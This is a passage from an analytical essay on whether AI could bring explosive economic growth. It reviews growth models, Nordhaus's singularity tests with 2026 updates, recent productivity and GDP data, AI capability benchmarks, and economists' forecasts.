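For the future, they set the elasticity at 0.3 and assume that ideas improve machines and machines help produce ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant, and growth reaches 2.5% in 2075. Even unlimited free output from all office and other cognitive work, which they count as a third of the economy, would raise total output by less than 20% if nothing else changed. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining jobs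 and the rest of the economy's capital doubled to match, the same formula would give an increase of nearly 140%.

Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about half a per cent a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. Yet the two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. Like the economist of 1400, an economist living through those years couldn't tell from output figures which future was coming.

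If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth instead rises from 4.2% in 2020 to nearly 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The forecast of small effects for decades therefore depends on assuming that AI resembles earlier automation.

Even the slow version comes close to exploding. A number that they call Φ measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it eventually settles at

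Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. The slow version has a Φ of 0.95, which gives 19% a year in the very long run if population grows by 1%. At 0.90 it would be 9%. The 0.95 assumes that capital's share of income settles at 36%, but the formula and values in the March 2026 draft actually give 41%. That would raise Φ to about 1.1 and make growth explode eventually. The correction probably makes little difference this century, since even the version with full automation looks the same as the others for 75 years.

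### How fast machines would have to take over

These models are more alike than their results suggest. Jones and Tonetti use almost the same estimate as Erdil and Besiroglu for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and both estimates come from the same research. In all of the models, growth can explode if machines can do everything. The models differ in the elasticity and in how fast machines take over the remaining tasks, and we can compare how much each difference matters.

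In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation adds about x/(1 − σ) to annual growth as long as capital's share of income is stable, where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity. Solving for x gives the pace of automation needed for a given growth rate.

| Elasticity | Remaining tasks taken over each year for 2% growth | For 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
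| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.4% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 12% |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 0.8% | 10% |

Jones and Tonetti's simulations begin with automation rates of 1.7% a year for business in general and 4% for the computer industry. Explosive growth would therefore require machines to take over human tasks six to ten times as fast as they have in business generally. The choice of elasticity changes this requirement by less than a factor of two. The pace of automation matters more, and it is harder to estimate from the past if AI differs from earlier machines.

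Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model misses several ways in which AI could raise this pace. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines for every task, so inventors can't concentrate on the tasks that hold up the rest, even though improving those would be most profitable. It doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't specifically speed up its own development. It also assumes that research will respond to spending and past knowledge as it did before, but AI might change this by helping scientists search the literature and choose better experiments.

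The point about inventors is probably the strongest, because people have often directed invention at a bottleneck, as they did with the steam engines that drained mines. Coey also suggests adding AI workers to the model as a separate input. That would change little by itself, because the model already lets machines replace people completely in any task they can do cheaply enough. It would matter if AI workers could take on many of the remaining tasks at once. Another suggestion is to let better machines make people more productive at the tasks they keep, so that a bottleneck could ease before machines take over the task. Coey acknowledges that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

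Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to the paper and to a talk by Jones, and it also disagrees mainly about timing. It gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth in 2040 and predicts at least 30% by then, because it expects automation sooner.

### If AI does the research on AI

Several models from 2026 address whether AI could speed up automation by improving itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in capability, which let AI do research tasks that used to need people, from gains in efficiency, which let the same computers run more automated researchers. Running more of them has the same effect as population growth in older growth models. In this model, a lasting acceleration needs both kinds of progress. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks take up more and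 more of the cost of research, and progress slows.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model of linked fields of innovation in which bottlenecks are also less restrictive. If automation advances fast enough in this model, growth can become infinite even when some tasks hold back the others.

In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines take over more tasks as data accumulates. More data or more capital alone gives only finite growth, but each makes the other more useful, and together they can produce infinite output at a finite date. Output becomes infinite in this way if the productivity of capital rises with any positive power of output, much as in the hyperbolic formula of the second view. But the model treats tasks as alike, so it leaves out the possibility that a few are far harder than the rest.

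Faster progress in AI research would not be enough on its own to remove the limit that labour sets on growth. Cooking, building and nursing involve physical work, and better software would speed them up only once someone had built robots to do that work or found another way to do it.

### What might become scarce after labour

Land, energy or raw materials could become the next limit on growth if AI did replace labour. GATE includes an optional fixed input, but its default weight is zero. With a weight of 0.1, doubling all the other inputs would raise output by 87%. Better technology would raise it by a further 25%, according to the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, so output would more than double and growth could accelerate. With a weight of 0.4, output would rise by only 89% even with better technology, and growth could not accelerate. These calculations assume that other inputs can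 partly make up for the fixed one. If nothing can replace it, even a small fixed input could stop growth, just as a single task that only humans can do could.

Governments could also create a bottleneck by reserving certain jobs for people, for instance in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to hold growth down for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. They point out that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government had given up by the 1840s. Those bans, however, were meant to keep new machines from reaching other countries. A government can more easily require human judges and doctors at home, and if enough essential jobs had such rules, labour would go on limiting growth even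 if AI could do the work.

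## Do present data show faster growth beginning?

Forecasters today have far better figures than anyone had in 1700. They also have a list of signs to look for. The economist William Nordhaus (2017) drew it up in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* to test whether progress in computing was about to push growth up without limit.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment). Growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. Labour becomes a bottleneck if the elasticity is below one. If it is above one, information capital takes a growing share of income, and growth keeps rising because this capital also helps to produce more of itself.

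In one simulation, the number of workers stayed constant, capital improved by 10% a year and the elasticity was 1.25. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then rose past the top of the chart after about 70 years. It passed Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

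Nordhaus then checked American data up to about 2014 for seven signs of such an acceleration, one in what consumers buy and six in production. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of these tests every month and has added others. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Sign of acceleration | Nordhaus, data to about 2014 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
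|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods whose prices fall fastest | No | Not included |
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above one) | Unclear, close to one | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Left out, because an acceleration could also lower the ratio |
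| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, slowly | One strong result, two mild ones |
| Productivity surges outside computing, a sign of gains that statistics miss | No | Planned |

Five of Nordhaus's seven results were negative or unclear. For the other two, he extended the trends in a straight line to see when each would reach 80%. Capital's share of income would reach that level in 2100, give or take twenty years, and information capital's share of all capital would take more than a century. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near".

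A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, accepted the results as evidence against an early acceleration. Based on economic arguments of this kind, the commenter would put the chance of an acceleration by 2100 at probably less than 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. That seems fair, because the 2100 date comes from extending a trend, as the forecast of 1400 did.

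### The same indicators in 2026

The Stanford researchers follow twelve indicators. For each, they fit a trend to the years before 2020 and simulate how far the series might have drifted by chance if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one above 80% as mild evidence. In July 2026 two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

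The two strong results, for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker evidence than the label suggests. The simulations assume a flat trend after 2010, so these two series ended up above most of them just by continuing to rise at their old pace.

Recent figures for labour's share fit this reading. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first put the second quarter at 52.8%, so it must have revised that figure upwards.) Nordhaus counted all other income as capital's, which makes capital's share 47%. If it rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate he used, it will reach 80% in about 2097. Capital's share is therefore growing about as fast as he projected,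 with no sign so far that AI has sped it up.

If nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three of the twelve indicators should have reached at least the mild level by chance. Six did, but three of those six measure software or computing equipment, so they largely reflect the same investment boom. One of the three shows a real change since Nordhaus wrote, when computing equipment was falling as a share of business equipment. That share has since returned to its level of the early 2000s.

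Real interest rates are also somewhat high. In theory they should rise before explosive growth, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. But other things can raise them too. The Federal Reserve has since begun raising rates to fight inflation, which will make later readings harder to interpret.

### Spending on AI and gains from AI

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4%. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) says the upward revision to investment came mainly from new figures for software prices, and that another estimate is due on 23 December.

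One quarter is poor evidence of a trend. Output also grew quickly in the third quarter of 2025, at 4.4%, but at only 0.5% in the next quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Growth in the first half of 2026 was a little over 2%. Growth therefore averaged about 2.3% over the four quarters to September, which is ordinary. Even at the 4.3% annual rate, output rose by only 1.1% during the quarter. With explosive growth of 30% a year, it would have risen by 6.8%.

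Growth has also risen before without staying high. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that between 2002 and 2024, American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

Much of the recent strength in the American economy comes from building AI. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made about $381 billion of capital investments in 2025, and their guidance to investors implies about $755 billion in 2026. Some of this spending is abroad or has little to do with AI, but the increase equals about 1.2% of American output.

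Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody later uses it for anything valuable. This spending can't keep doubling for long, because it already equals about 2.4% of American output, and three more doublings would take it to almost a fifth. For growth to stay high after that, AI has to make the rest of the economy more productive.

The usual way to separate the two effects is to write

growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + α × growth of capital per hour

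Stanford's tracker shows no break in total factor productivity, where lasting gains from using AI should appear. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain. If α is one third, raising capital per hour by 3% raises output per hour by 1%, even if nobody has found a better way of working.

Output per hour has grown faster than before the pandemic, but its growth is not speeding up. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised increases of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. The 2.1% figure came out before the revision to total output, which will probably raise it by two or three tenths of a percentage point.

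Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Imas at first found gains from AI in studies of individual workers but not in national totals. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas thought the totals were starting to show gains too. Imas may be right, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared. If growth varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, a rise of 0.7 points would take about 33 years to confirm, according to the detection formula used earlier for Britain.

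### What AI systems can do

Measures of AI capability have changed far more than any of these. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

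The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

OpenAI has published figures from its laboratory, where AI might speed up AI research. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) looks at research tasks that staff hand to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

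Output rises much less than these scores do, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Suppose a researcher's job consisted entirely of such tasks, done one after another, and agents did 46% of them instantly. The researcher would finish in 54% of the time and so get 85% more done. If agents did only 23% of the tasks, the researcher would get 30% more done. Doubling the success rate therefore raises output by about two fifths, and by less if someone has to check the agents' work. The scores also come from work that is easy to hand over and judge, which leaves out most of what nurses, builders and managers do.

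### Is AI more like cotton or computers?

The early British cotton industry grew rapidly for decades before output per person clearly rose. If AI is following the same path, we should expect a booming industry and unremarkable national figures now. But computers also improved very fast, with much less effect on growth. According to Nordhaus, machines now process information millions of billions of times faster and more cheaply than the fastest human calculators of the nineteenth century. Yet American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1% a year between 2000 and 2014.

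One way to tell the two cases apart is to compare how fast people's use of a product rises with how fast its price falls. If people use ten times as much computing and its price falls by 90%, they spend the same as before, and computing's share of the economy doesn't grow. If the price falls by only 80%, spending doubles. Nordhaus thinks computing can come to dominate the economy only if its use keeps growing faster than its price falls.

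By this test, AI is somewhere in between. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) note that national statistics show the investment in data centres but little effect downstream. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives one reason: the price of a given level of AI capability falls almost as fast as the quality-adjusted amount of AI rises, much as happened with computer chips. Revenue is growing at historically fast rates, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but is still small. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of American output.

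So far, AI resembles cotton in its investment and revenue but computers in its effect on productivity. Computers may also be a misleading precedent, because they took over calculations within a job, whereas the Remote Labor Index counts whole projects that AI completes well enough for a client to accept. If that score keeps rising and there is still no effect on productivity, AI's limitations will become a less plausible explanation for the delay.

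### What economists and AI researchers expect

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Nine are between 0.07 and 1.3 percentage points, three are between 1.5 and 2.8, and the other two are 18 and 30.

Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest. He assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that automation will be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs in those tasks fall by 27%. Since labour is only part of total cost, productivity rises by 0.71% over the decade. At the other end, Korinek and Suh model an economy in which AI can do all work within twenty years, and Epoch AI's GATE model projects that the world could have enough computing power to automate most tasks in about the same time.

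The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some refer to productivity and others to output, and the two highest are rates of total growth in a model. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Different expectations of AI explain much, but not all, of this range. If we apply Acemoglu's formula to every task in the economy and keep his cost savings, productivity rises by about 15% in ten years, or 1.4% a year. That is twenty times his forecast, but still far from explosive growth. A much higher forecast also requires different economic assumptions, such as that firms can keep adding machines that do the work of people, or that AI speeds up research.

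Surveys also point to a disagreement about economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. According to its abstract, the median respondent in every group expected substantial AI progress by 2030 but growth of only 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically assume 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

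The survey also asked what would follow if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the answers: growth would be 3.5% a year by 2050, about ten million fewer people would have jobs, and the richest tenth would hold 80% of all wealth. So even with very capable AI, these respondents expect growth to rise by about one percentage point. Clancy and Besiroglu's debate showed a similar gap, since they gave very different odds of explosive growth while assuming the same AI. But the survey's scenario covers many tasks, not all of them, and in the models with bottlenecks that difference can decide whether growth explodes.

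Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. Their disagreement with forecasters of explosive growth is also partly about AI itself, because they see a growing gap between its results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

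Erdil's disagreement with people who expect an early explosion is mainly about when AI will be able to replace workers. He and Besiroglu argued in their earlier paper that growth could become explosive once it can. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

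Economists and AI experts gave the same median forecast in the survey, so profession explains little of the disagreement. Forecasters who expect small gains in the next decade mostly assume that AI will take over few tasks. The larger disagreement is about what happens after AI can do most tasks, and there is no evidence on that yet from any economy.

### What output statistics miss

Some of AI's benefits never appear in measured output. In an August 2026 report on the chip designer Nvidia, listed on its page *Phil Trammell*, Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. Epoch AI thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. The unmeasured growth comes mostly from building AI.

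Consumers also get more value from AI than they pay for. Stanford HAI puts this extra value at $172 billion a year in the United States, 54% more than a year earlier. The increase equals about 0.2% of US output. Adding both corrections would raise recent growth by about half a percentage point, which matters for economic policy but is too small to hide explosive growth.

Better measurement may not solve the whole problem. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could advance explosively without a large rise in output growth, even with perfect statistics. Leaving aside investment and trade, output growth is a weighted average of the growth in each good:

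g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

where each g on the right is the growth in the quantity of one good and each σ is that good's share of spending.

In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People already have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. When music makes up half of spending, output growth is 3%, and it eventually falls to 1%. Measured growth is lower than it would have been without the invention, even though people are better off, because they have just as much food and now have music too.

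If AI invents new goods very quickly, the same thing could happen on a larger scale. People would soon spend little of their money on goods that AI makes almost free, and more on newer, scarcer ones. Trammell suggests that this shift may help explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He accepts that output is a good guide to prosperity when we compare countries, or one country over time, but it doesn't reliably show which of two possible futures would be better.

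The argument cannot explain why output growth looks ordinary today, because there is no independent sign that the quantities of most goods are growing explosively. It matters more for forecasts. Trammell gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or the human touch, will permanently limit growth before the growth rate rises more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen, he gives a one in four chance that growth still peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. Together these make even odds that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate. If it does, it could go far higher. He points out that an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year if all its young survive, and he thinks robots that build robots might eventually do better.

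Trammell therefore recommends choosing a measure to fit the question. Energy use shows how quickly an economy is using up physical resources, and output growth may be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to change. The most direct measure for detecting the acceleration that growth models predict is probably one in the Stanford tracker, to which he contributes. It is the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making more machines without human labour, and labour would no longer limit growth in that industry.

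Like coal's share of energy in 1700, this measure tracks the limit itself and could move well before total output does. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly for electronics, and the highest figure for any industry was below its peak from earlier in the century.
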